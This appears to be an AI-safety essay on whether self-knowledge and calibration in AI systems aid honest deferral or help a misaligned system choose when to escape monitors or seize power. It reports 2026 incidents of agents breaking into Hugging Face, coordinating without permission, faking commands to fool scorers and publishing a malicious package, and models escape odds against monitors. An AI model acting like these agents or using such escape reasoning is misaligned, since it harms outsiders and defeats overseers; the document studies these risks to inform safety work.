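Even when people take a warning seriously, they may fix the wrong thing. Suppose developers catch a system lying and train it with a penalty for each lie they detect. The system may learn to be honest, or it may learn to tell only lies the developers won't detect. Both outcomes reduce the number of lies detected. Companies may also keep using systems they know are unsafe if they expect their competitors to do the same.

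Warnings should also become less common as systems become more capable, because a system that can better predict which attempts people will notice will get caught less often. There may never be a long period of clumsy attempts, since understanding why power would be useful takes much the same knowledge as understanding why getting caught would be bad for the system. Developers could then see fewer incidents and wrongly conclude that their safety training had worked.

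The better a system with bad goals is at judging when to act, the less people can learn from the absence of a visible attempt. Suppose people think there is a 50% chance that a system has bad goals. If a system with bad goals would make a visible attempt within a year 80% of the time, a year without one should lower their estimate to about 17%. If it would do so only 5% of the time, their estimate should fall only to about 49%.

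### The break-ins of 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the July break-in a "warning shot" for the company and the world. The break-in showed that AI agents can get around security controls, coordinate without permission and attack outside companies without anyone telling them to. But it was not a test of how well the agents could predict their own success, so it can't show whether overconfidence made them act too early.

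The agents also don't seem to have been waiting for a chance to take over. They were taking a cybersecurity test, ExploitGym, in which they had to use specified software flaws to retrieve hidden data. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the unauthorized message board they used to coordinate.

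Better self-knowledge might not have stopped the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents were already very confident that their tasks were impossible, but looked for a way to cheat instead of giving up. Most already had the hidden data but mistakenly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained it, so they broke into Hugging Face largely to learn how the scoring worked. Correctly predicting failure may have made these agents more dangerous because they were unwilling to stop.

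The four break-ins by Claude models that Anthropic investigated in 2026 don't fit the description of a patient system either. Anthropic attributed them to recklessness and biased reasoning about whether the outside world was real, and found no attempts at concealment and no goals beyond the assigned tasks. But even a limited incident can harm outsiders. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

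OpenAI's experience also shows that people can miss a warning. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and others getting unauthorized internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on June 27. The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on July 11. OpenAI responded much more forcefully after the break-in, pausing reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release and tightening its monitoring.

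Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, worries that future groups of agents could hide their tracks better. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, agents had faked commands, so the record showed one command while the computer ran another. The fakes they found were small, obvious tests aimed at the automated scorer. Cotra thinks the agents could easily have been much stealthier if they had been trying to fool people.

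## Which kinds of self-knowledge help and which are hazardous

An agent that can tell when its own code patches are broken may not know whether it could get past a bank's security team. Both abilities count as capability self-knowledge, but an engineer needs the first, while a thief would prefer the second. The table compares four kinds of self-knowledge. Its ratings are rough judgments, not measurements.

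| Kind of self-knowledge | What it adds to honesty and deferral | What it adds to strategy |
|---|---|---|
| After-the-fact confidence in an answer | A lot: people can check the doubtful work and accept the rest | Some: a system can find flaws in a harmful tool before using it |
| Advance forecasts on routine work | A lot: a system can hand over a job before doing any damage | Some: it can choose profitable jobs and reliable steps |
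| Forecasts of rare, costly acts against people who resist | Little: few ordinary jobs need them | A lot: it can wait for a good opportunity |
| Knowledge of what others believe about its abilities | Some: it can correct a user who overrates it | A lot: it can bluff, or hide an ability without looking suspicious |

An AI system's confidence estimates after it attempts a task mostly help people decide what to check. For coding agents, Kaddour and colleagues describe accepting patches with high estimates automatically and sending the rest to human reviewers. Work cited in the survey by Liu and colleagues found that people who take advice from AI can make better decisions with a less accurate system if its confidence more reliably separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

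An agent that can forecast its failures before acting can prevent damage that it could only detect if it judged its work afterward. An agent also needs these forecasts to find and replace the weakest step in any plan, including a harmful one.

Apart from security testing, few ordinary jobs require a system to forecast whether it could defeat people trying to stop it. An honest system could also use such a forecast to warn its developers that it would probably get past a particular monitor, which would help them fix the monitor. A system with bad goals would have reason to hide the forecast, and its developers could not tell from its silence whether it knew it could get past the monitor.

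A system that knows what others believe about its abilities can correct a user who trusts it too much, or exploit that trust. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model announced an action and then chose one, which could differ from the announcement. Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced 84% of the time when the stakes were low. Once a crisis turned nuclear, most of its actions were more aggressive than its announcements. Gemini 3 Flash described its reputation for unpredictability as a tool. Payne told the models to assess credibility on every turn, so the results show that they can reason this way but not how often they would do so unprompted.

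### Why one score can't measure the danger

AUROC summarizes the ROC curve in one number, but different uses of self-knowledge depend on different parts of the curve. The curve plots the share of feasible tasks a system attempts (TPR) against the share of infeasible tasks it attempts (FPR) as it lowers the confidence it requires to attempt a task. It runs from the bottom left, where the system attempts nothing, to the top right, where it attempts everything.

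In the post that preceded their paper, Barkan and colleagues point out that an overconfident agent that accepts every contract is at the top right of the curve. Correcting its cutoff moves it to the middle. A system that would be shut down after one failed escape should stay at the bottom left and act only when it is as confident as it ever gets. Sandbagging doesn't correspond to any point on the curve, because hitting a target score depends on calibration.

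Barkan and colleagues modeled such an escape. A system wants to copy itself out of its developer's computers and comes across one possible security weakness after another. Let f be the share of weaknesses it could exploit undetected, and m the share of its failed attempts that monitors catch. If the system runs for long enough, its chance of escaping before anyone catches it is

P(escape) = f·TPR / (f·TPR + (1 − f)·m·FPR)

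Researchers used models' forecasts on Python tasks as a stand-in for forecasts about security weaknesses. Many models were about twice as likely to escape as a system that chose its attempts at random, and newer models showed no upward trend. These estimates are imprecise because most models gave their highest confidence to only 50 to 100 tasks, and three gave it to seven or fewer. Writing a correct function is also a poor proxy for writing code that a monitor would miss.

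Two hypothetical systems with the same AUROC, 0.7, can pose very different risks. System C recognizes with certainty 40% of the tasks it can do, but can't distinguish the rest from tasks it can't do. System D recognizes with certainty 40% of the tasks it can't do, but can't distinguish the rest from tasks it can do. Suppose each could exploit 10% of the weaknesses it meets, and monitors catch every failed attempt. A system choosing at random would escape 10% of the time and D about 16% of the time, but C would almost certainly escape if it waited for a weakness it knew it could exploit.

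D would still be useful for routine work, since it could turn down 40% of the hopeless jobs without giving up any it could do. Developers could avoid the hazard by training systems to be like D, but those systems would be too unreliable for jobs where a mistake does serious harm. For example, an agent that could delete a customer's records might need a 99% chance of success before it acts. If D can do 60 of every 100 such jobs, only 71% of the jobs it accepts will succeed. C could safely take the jobs it is certain about, but the skill that makes deferral work in these cases would also make an escape likely.

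### What past results can correct

Anyone with a record of a system's results can correct a consistent error in its confidence, as rescaling did for coding agents. But no correction can separate successes from failures if the system gave them all the same estimate. Keeping an agent badly calibrated is therefore weak protection against a malicious user who has its logs. The second problem, poor discrimination, is an obstacle for both honest and malicious users.

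The record of a model's past performance has to come from similar work. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set a confidence threshold using MMLU exam questions and applied it to ARC, a set of school science questions. The threshold was so strict for the Qwen and Gemma models that none of their answers passed. The paper concludes that the method needs some graded examples from the new subject.

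Neither an AI system nor anyone else has a record of similar work to draw on for a first attempt to seize power. Miscalibration that is easy to fix on routine jobs could therefore persist in this case, where it would matter a great deal. A system needs good discrimination to pick the best of several plans, but it needs the actual probability of success to decide whether that plan is worth the risk.

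### Conflicts that nobody can rehearse

It is unclear whether a system that learned good calibration from thousands of software repairs could apply it to a conflict it has never practiced. Research on transfer has mostly used questions with known answers, with mixed results. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), a rescaling fitted to one of three datasets improved calibration on all of them. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), a calibrator trained on seven datasets gave the best calibration of the methods tested on GAIA, a test of AI agents not used in its training. But it transferred best between tasks that required similar thinking.

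Calibration seems to transfer more easily than discrimination. The method in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) lowered calibration error by about 14 percentage points on question sets it had not trained on, but barely changed AUROC, a measure of discrimination. The benefit was smaller when one of the sets contained many obscure people and things. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found no consistent improvement from transferring confidence information between factual recall, logic and mathematics.

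Even within trivia, a model can know much more about its abilities in some subjects than in others. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), Gemma-2's confidence was more than three times as informative in its best subject as in its worst. All four models tested did worst on science and technology.

A conflict differs from all of these tests because the opponent is trying to make the forecast wrong. The closest evidence comes from contests between models. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates among ten models and had each debater privately state its chance of winning after each of three speeches. The average estimate rose from 73% after the first speech to 83% after the last. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished at 75% or higher, although only one could win.

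Information from outside helped, but only partly. When Prasad and Nguyen told models that they were debating an identical copy and had exactly a 50% chance of winning, the models' average estimate started at 50% but rose to 57% by the end. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. People have a similar bias. College debaters in an earlier study gave themselves a 65% chance of winning on average.

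Payne's war games suggest that a good record can mislead. In games without a deadline, Claude predicted its opponents' moves well, with an average error of 85 points on an escalation scale that went up to 1,000, and it won all six games against other models. With a deadline, it won two of six. GPT-5.2 had usually shown restraint, but it escalated sharply when it was about to run out of time. In one game, Gemini cited that restraint and predicted a conventional attack on the final turn, but GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign. There were few games, and the games with deadlines used different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole change. The models were also forecasting an opponent's moves, which is only part of forecasting their own success.

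If calibration does carry over to conflicts, training agents to judge when to hand over software repairs would also make them somewhat better at deciding when to seize power. Protection would then have to come from the agents' goals and from security that keeps their real chance of success low.

If skill at forecasting on routine work doesn't carry over to takeover attempts, developers can improve that skill with less worry about a takeover. But many harmful acts are routine too. A system that sends fraudulent emails gets feedback every day, so it could learn which frauds work just as a coding agent learns which repairs work.

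Bad forecasts can also cause conflict. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies a standard model from the study of war, in which two sides either divide some resources or fight over them. Fighting destroys a share d. A side that expects to win with probability p therefore expects p(1 − d) from fighting. If the sides put their own chances of winning at p₁ and p₂, a deal that both prefer to war exists only if

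(p₁ + p₂)(1 − d) < 1

When the two sides agree about the odds, p₁ + p₂ = 1 and such a deal always exists. If both are 75% confident of winning, as in most of the debates, a deal exists only if war would destroy more than a third of the resources.

Goldstein expects people and AI systems to disagree about their odds of winning a war because they would have no earlier war between them to learn from and each side may bluff. He recommends measuring AI capabilities better. But accurate forecasts wouldn't guarantee peace. If AI systems were quickly becoming more powerful, people might not trust them to keep a deal later, and might attack while still able to win.

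### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation shows how the benefit and the danger trade off. Let q be the chance that a system has bad goals. Suppose better self-knowledge prevents accidental harm a if its goals are good, and adds harm s if they are bad. Then

change in expected harm = q·s − (1 − q)·a

Better self-knowledge lowers expected harm only if

q < a / (a + s)

If a is 1 and s is 99, the break-even point is 1%.

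| Chance of bad goals | Change in expected harm |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | −0.90 |
| 1% | 0 |
| 5% | +4.00 |

The break-even point should differ for each kind of self-knowledge. For confidence in ordinary answers, a and s might both be 1, so the improvement would be worthwhile unless the system was more likely than not to have bad goals. For forecasts of acts against people who resist, a might be 0.01 while s stays at 99, which would put the break-even point at about a one in ten thousand chance of bad goals. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why someone could reasonably want the first improvement and oppose the second in the same system.

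The calculation is a poor guide to any particular decision. Nobody knows q to within a factor of ten for a powerful future system, and the table shows that an error of that size can reverse the answer. Training can also change q. Rewarding a system for admitting its limits might make it more honest in general, or might only teach it to say what its graders want to hear.

The added harm, s, also depends on how capable the system is and how well people watch it. Suppose that, in the escape model, a system could exploit 1% of the weaknesses it meets, and self-knowledge raises the ratio of its true positive rate to its false positive rate from 1 to 2.

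| Share of failed attempts caught | Chance of escape, choosing at random | Chance of escape with self-knowledge | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0 points |
| 10% | 9.2% | 16.8% | 7.6 points |
| 1% | 50.3% | 66.9% | 16.6 points |
| 0.1% | 91.0% | 95.3% | 4.3 points |

Self-knowledge is most dangerous when monitors catch some failures but miss others. If they catch every failure, it adds little because the system rarely stays in operation long enough to find a weakness it can use. It also adds little if they catch almost none, because the system can keep trying until something works. Ability matters in a similar way, since a weak system can't succeed whatever it knows about itself, and an overwhelmingly strong one hardly needs to choose when to act.

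The accident harm avoided, a, shrinks if an outside predictor would have caught the same mistakes, and may grow if people trust a more reliable system with riskier work.

Failed attempts complicate the calculation further because people learn from them. If better forecasts prevent a clumsy attempt that would have warned people, s should include the harm that the warning might have averted. But s could be negative if better forecasts keep a system from starting a destructive fight it was bound to lose.

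### Alignment property or dangerous capability

Some people argue that an AI system's ignorance of its limits is an alignment failure, because a system can't reliably stay within limits it doesn't know. An agent with good goals can still ruin a database by taking on a job it can't do, and an agent that underrates itself may refuse to help people who need it.

Chen and colleagues treat self-awareness as something developers should align, although their version is mostly about knowing whether a task is possible. An agent has to recognize an impossible task, act on that judgment, and respond well when someone asks it to reconsider. They score its response to such a challenge as

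P(right afterwards, given wrong before) − P(wrong afterwards, given right before)

An agent scores zero if it always changes its mind or never does. To score high, it must correct its mistakes and keep its sound judgments.

This position is convincing about reliability, but knowing its limits doesn't give a system good goals or even make it cautious. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, then on the same turn threatened a strategic nuclear strike. A system can also be fairly safe without knowing its limits if it has to get approval before every risky step.

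Others want developers to track self-knowledge as a dangerous capability. *Self-Awareness*, the taxonomy drafted at OpenAI, takes this view because knowledge of oneself is part of the strategic awareness a system would need to seek power. But it also suggests that introspection, by giving a system direct access to its real aims, could make it harder for the system to lie about them, especially if developers have tools to inspect its internal workings.

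Barkan and colleagues think that poor self-knowledge limits some of the risk from current models, but that calibration could improve quickly, so testing should continue. They suggest measuring models' forecasts on tasks where the models try to slip hidden behavior past a monitor. These results would be more informative about escape than another AUROC from ordinary coding tasks, particularly if researchers reported the bottom left of the ROC curve. However, a system could misstate its confidence to seem harmless, so researchers would also need to measure its choices.

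Tracking self-knowledge would matter less if it grew with general ability regardless of what developers did. Liu and colleagues found that larger models usually do better on measures of metacognition, but the evidence comes from a few studies of either small models or commercial ones of unknown size. Among reasoning models, the most capable were not always the best at judging their own answers, and in some families the smallest did better than larger ones. The trend in Claude models' forecasts supports a link between self-knowledge and ability, but the lack of a trend in the GPT and Llama families counts against it.

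Part of any apparent trend may also come from how the tests measure self-knowledge. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) explains that how well a system separates its right answers from its wrong ones depends heavily on how good it is at the task. A stronger model can therefore score higher even if it is no better at judging its own answers relative to its ability.

If self-knowledge develops along with general ability, declining to train it would only delay the hazard, and in the meantime people would go without systems that honestly hand over tasks they can't do. If it has to be trained separately, developers can choose which kinds to improve, although competition will limit that choice. Customers will pay for agents that know which jobs to hand over, and few will ask whether the same training helps an agent decide when to act against them.

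## Reporting uncertainty without a model of oneself

Developers who want reliable probabilities without the strategic risks could try to build a system that has no model of itself. Part of this is easy. A weather program trained to minimize its Brier score learns how often rain follows each set of readings. Neither the readings nor the outcomes contain information about the program, so it can become perfectly calibrated without representing its own existence.

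"Will I get this right?" is a different question. Let x be the readings, y the outcome and a the program's answer. Then

chance of rain = P(y = rain, given x)

chance of being right = P(a = y, given x)

Replacing a weather program with a better one can change the chance that its forecast is right, but not the chance of rain. For a yes-or-no forecast, the chance of being right can usually be worked out from the program's estimate of the chance of rain. This fails if someone moves the program to a mountain valley where rain falls on half the days to which it gives a 30% chance. Predicting that failure requires knowing which places the program's training records covered.

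### Two ways to arrive at 55%

Imagine a hospital program that estimates the chance that a patient with stomach pain has appendicitis. It gives 55% for a man of forty because, in thousands of records of similar adults, 55% had it. It also gives 55% for a girl of six, but it has seen few children. Two theories fit those few records equally well. If children's symptoms mean the same as adults', her chance is 80%, and if they don't, it is 30%. The program averages the two:

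0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%

| | Man of forty | Girl of six |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 55% | 55% |
| Source of the uncertainty | The symptoms are ambiguous | The records don't show which theory is right |
| Estimate after many more similar records | About 55% | About 80% or about 30% |

Both estimates may be the best the records allow, but the girl's is a better reason to call a specialist, who may know which theory is right. The program could show this by reporting a range of 30% to 80% for her. It wouldn't need a model of itself to do that, because "these records contain few children" is a fact about a dataset. The statement "I learned from these records, so I may be wrong about her" also connects the dataset to the program, but an engineer could make that connection with a simple rule that flags every patient under 12.

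A program can also have enough data and still calculate badly. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call this computational uncertainty, since more computation would reduce it even without more data. They propose putting error bars around a system's probabilities and being more cautious when the bars are wide. For example, a hospital that accepts treatments with less than a 5% chance of serious harm might reject one estimated at 3% if the error bars run from 1% to 8%.

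These error bars are a form of capability self-knowledge. They describe how far a particular network's answer is likely to be from the correct calculation, and a better-trained network would have narrower bars on the same data. A system can therefore measure its own reliability without situational awareness, as the scan-labeling program described earlier did. This becomes dangerous when the system can connect that measurement to its own actions and plan with it.

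### The self-unaware oracle

In AI safety, an oracle is a system that only answers questions. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (Byrnes, 2019) proposed one that would learn by predicting hidden pieces of a huge dataset, such as the whole internet. Its model of the world would include people, companies and computers, but would not label anything as "me", "my action" or "a result of my action".

Suppose this oracle runs on a supercomputer in Mexico. It might learn from news stories that an AI project uses that machine, but it would not conclude that it is the project. To look for a cancer treatment, people would use software to search the oracle's world model for the most likely story in which someone finds a cure within ten years. They would then test the treatment in the story themselves. Byrnes argued that the oracle could not plan to manipulate its users or protect itself, because it would not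 know that it had outputs for anyone to read.

The oracle could still have accurate information about its own abilities. If newspapers reported that the Mexican oracle gets 60% of medical questions right, the oracle could learn that figure like any other fact. But it could not tell that the figure applied to the question it was answering, so a person would have to decide when to seek a second opinion.

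One commenter replied that nobody can tell in advance whether a trained model will be self-unaware. Knowing that you affect the world often helps you predict it, so training that rewards good predictions could produce an unintended self-model. One of Byrnes's examples of a suitable design resembled the human neocortex, and humans are self-aware.

Byrnes withdrew two of his examples. He had written that any fixed computation from an input to an output would be self-unaware, but later decided this was wrong. He had also described an idealized computer that searches for the program that best predicts the internet, but that program could have a model of itself even if the search doesn't. The commenter agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe, but disagreed with Byrnes about whether anyone could build one. Evidence from today's chatbots can't resolve this, because developers deliberately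 train them to answer as AI assistants.

Byrnes himself pointed out that the oracle might read about itself. If it helped cure cancer, the news would be full of stories about the oracle in Mexico. If people then asked for a cure for Alzheimer's, the most likely story might be that scientists in Mexico consult their oracle. To complete that story, the system would have to predict its own answer. It could do so only roughly, since a perfect prediction would require simulating itself simulating itself. If it wrongly predicted that the Mexican oracle manipulates people, its answer could contain that manipulation. Byrnes thought such an error very unlikely, but suggested asking for a story in which the discoverers have no access to an AI oracle.

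Others questioned whether a system needs a self-model to behave dangerously. Evolution has no model of itself, yet it produces organisms that protect themselves. Something similar could happen if people kept shutting down some prediction projects and copying others. The surviving projects might share biases that help keep them running, although none of them planned this. Byrnes replied that a process that repeats lucky accidents is much easier to control than one with foresight. That reply is fairly convincing for the treacherous turn, since a system that can't foresee the results of its actions can't wait for a good moment to act.

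The proposal doesn't help much with agents. Byrnes expected that a self-unaware agent would immediately start to model itself and adjust its behavior to that model. The engineer with a broken login service would get advice from Byrnes's oracle, but would still have to make the repair herself or give the job to another system.

### Averaging over theories

Bengio and Cohen's 2025 paper proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would also answer questions without pursuing goals. One part, the world model, proposes theories about what causes what. Each theory gets a weight that depends on its length in bits, L, and on how well it fits the data:

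weight ∝ 2^(−L) × P(data, given the theory)

The other part, the inference machine, averages the theories' predictions:

P(answer, given the question) = Σ weight × P(answer, given the question and the theory)

where the weights add up to 1. In the hospital example, both theories had a weight of one half. If the theory that children differ from adults took three more bits to state, it would get an eighth of the other theory's weight, and the estimate for the girl would rise from 55% to about 74%. The answer therefore depends partly on the language in which the system writes its theories, and Bengio and colleagues call the choice of language an important question. Nobody can list every possible theory, so a neural network would learn to approximate the average.

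Averaging is meant to prevent a system from settling on one theory when another fits equally well. Suppose a drug has no chance of causing serious harm under one theory and a 60% chance under the other. A system that picked the first theory would approve the drug, while one that weighted both equally would report a 30% chance of harm.

People can partly check this averaging from outside. If a system's direct answer is 55%, its answers about the separate theories should also combine to 55%. *Latent Coherence* (2026) describes such a test for frontier language models, which have had no training of this kind. It cites earlier work in which language models broke simpler rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its opposite must add up to 100%. Passing the test would not prove accuracy, because a program that gave rain a 90% chance and no rain a 10% chance every day in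 a desert would be consistent but usually wrong.

Scientist AI is supposed to lack goals because its training compares it only with a fixed dataset and each question has one correct probability. That leaves it no choice between answers with different effects on the world. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, contrast an ordinary classifier with one whose training counts one type of case twice. If the true chance of that type is 55%, the second classifier gets its best training score by giving

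(2 × 0.55) / (2 × 0.55 + 0.45) ≈ 71%

The evidence is the same, but the training has built in a preference.

To avoid situational awareness, the system would keep no memory between questions, so the same question would always get the same answer. Bengio and colleagues recognize that a question could still reveal the system's circumstances, for example by mentioning the AI or its earlier answers. They recommend leaving out such references or, if that isn't possible, telling the system to assume it is cut off from the world.

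### From ignorance to disinterest

A later version of the design relies less on keeping the system ignorant of itself. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a central component, the Predictor, that can forecast the effects of its own published answers. They argue that it would be safe because it has no stake in those effects.

Many questions don't require such forecasts. In LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, an account by the organization that is building the system, the Predictor receives the statement that it will rain in Montreal on January 1, 2030, and returns 0.05. Rain doesn't respond to forecasts, but traffic does. Suppose a road has an 80% chance of a jam if nobody publishes a forecast, and every percentage point in a published forecast keeps enough drivers away to lower that chance by half a point. A published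 forecast q is then accurate only if

q = 0.8 − 0.5q

which gives about 53%. To find this number, the Predictor has to estimate what would happen if software published different values of q.

The Predictor must not treat its own published number as evidence. You learn something about the road from a good forecaster's published 90%, but not from a 90% that someone typed in by hand. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that this distinction matters only when a predictor models the process that generates its own reports. The paper's design therefore allows the system to model itself, much as Byrnes's oracle might learn to do from the news.

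The safety argument now depends mostly on training. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly to make the prediction come true. Training that scores the Predictor only against a fixed set of past records never rewards this trick. Developers also must not choose between versions of the Predictor based on what happened after people used them.

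Bengio and colleagues turn this into a bound:

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Randomly initialized Predictors can be sorted into groups with similar training scores. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the most that training could multiply a group's share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. But neither R nor C can be calculated directly in practice.

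To illustrate why R might be tiny, they imagine a Predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies and would have to miss 10,000 separate dangers to cause a planned harm. If the misses were independent and each had a 1% chance, the chance of all of them happening would be 10^(−20,000). They stress that the bound doesn't assume independence. One shared flaw could cause all the misses, so the true share could be far larger.

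The argument covers hidden goals in the Predictor, but not agents that people build on top of it or mistakes it makes because it has too little data or computation. The Predictor could be harmless and still give the wrong probability for the six-year-old girl.

Scientist AI may decline to answer because the answer could cause harm, regardless of how confident it is. The Predictor always produces a number, and separate software withholds it if releasing it would raise the risk of harm too much. In one of LawZero's examples, a recipe has a 55% chance of producing a deadly toxin, and the software withholds this figure because releasing it would have a 30% chance of causing harm. A doctor who gets no answer would therefore need another signal to know whether the question was dangerous or the estimate was unreliable.

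Bengio and colleagues also want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail, a system that checks another AI's proposed actions and blocks risky ones. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) object to this use. They prove, under assumptions from cryptography, that filters can miss harmful prompts to some models and harmful outputs from some models. They also argue that people sometimes can't find out how harmful an action is without carrying it out.

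The 2025 proposal requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it checks. Ball and colleagues' simplest objection is to ask why people with a trustworthy system that capable would use the untrusted one. One answer is that a system that only gives probabilities doesn't carry out tasks, such as repairing a login service. Software could add this ability by repeatedly querying the system about which action would work and then taking that action, but Bengio and colleagues warn that this would turn Scientist AI into an agent.

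### Telling only the overseer

Another design keeps the ordinary agent but withholds estimates of its success from it. An outside predictor, which can forecast as well as or better than the agent, gives them only to overseers. The login repair might then go as follows:

1. The predictor reads the request and the agent's record on similar jobs, and estimates a 72% chance of success.
2. Software that assigns the work compares this with the action threshold. If the threshold is 83%, the engineer gets the job. If it is 50%, the agent gets it without seeing the estimate.
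3. When the agent submits a patch, the predictor estimates the chance that it works, and the engineer checks the most doubtful patches first.

This keeps most of the benefit of routing and review. The engineer also doesn't have to trust the agent's account of its own confidence, although the agent could still distort its record by failing on purpose.

The design loses the benefit of an agent that can stop itself midway through a job. Suppose 100 jobs look identical at the start, and the agent would complete 80 of them. Each success earns 1 point and each failure loses 5. The agent would lose 20 points by attempting them all and earn nothing by handing them all over. But suppose it can sometimes recognize trouble partway through. It stops before doing damage in 10 of the 20 jobs it would fail, and needlessly abandons 4 of the 80 it would complete. It then earns 76 points and loses 50, for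 a gain of 26. No estimate made at the start could achieve this, because all the jobs looked the same.

So far, neither outside monitors nor agents' own estimates have helped much to stop bad coding runs early, so the design's disadvantage is currently smaller than the example suggests. It would grow if agents got better at noticing when a run is going badly. The agent also couldn't tell a user who asks how sure it is what the predictor estimates, or use that estimate to decide which step needs help.

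Withholding the estimates also doesn't remove any information about its chances that the agent's own activations already contain.

### How the knowledge gets back

An agent can learn about its limits from the jobs it receives. If it knew that overseers were using the strict filter described earlier, it could infer that any job it received had about a 94% chance of success. Overseers could hide this by giving it some jobs at random, but more jobs would then fail.

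Feedback is harder to hide, because a coding agent needs error messages to do its work, and those messages also show it where it goes wrong. In the contract experiment, Claude Sonnet 3.5 became much more selective after a few results. Developers could erase an agent's memory after every job, but it would then also forget what it had learned about the customer's software.

A system without memory can still learn about its past from new training data. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to add the observed consequences of one Predictor's answers to the next one's training data. The new version could then learn how often the old one was right, and the two might have similar weaknesses. Byrnes's oracle could learn something similar from the news.

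Models can also learn about their abilities from published studies in their training data. A paper on GPT-4.1's overconfidence is most useful to GPT-4.1 if the model can identify itself, which it may not be able to do unless its name is in the system prompt. To use a more general finding, such as that coding agents overrate their patches, a model only needs to recognize that it is a coding agent. Such findings may be out of date for a new model, but they could still lead it to lower its estimates of its own success.

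Removing all such information from the training data would be difficult. One commenter on Byrnes's proposal had worked for a company that removed personal details from advertising data. The resulting data met the legal standard, but the company later found that it could still narrow each record down to about three people. Papers about AI systems could contain similar clues even if developers deleted the models' names.

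Giving an agent access to the outside predictor would undo the separation. Companies would have a reason to allow it, since an agent that could look up its chances midway might gain some of those 26 points. Even yes-or-no replies could reveal a lot if the agent could ask whether its chance of success was above any number it chose. Each reply would halve the remaining range, so seven would locate the chance to within one percentage point. A guardrail that blocks risky actions also leaks information, because each refusal helps the agent learn which plans will pass.

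Fornasiere and colleagues would stop public users of Scientist AI from asking about agents' behavior. This would prevent an agent with public access from asking whether its plan would work, but it would also stop the engineer from asking whether the agent could repair her login service. She would need special access, and an agent working on her computer might be able to use it.
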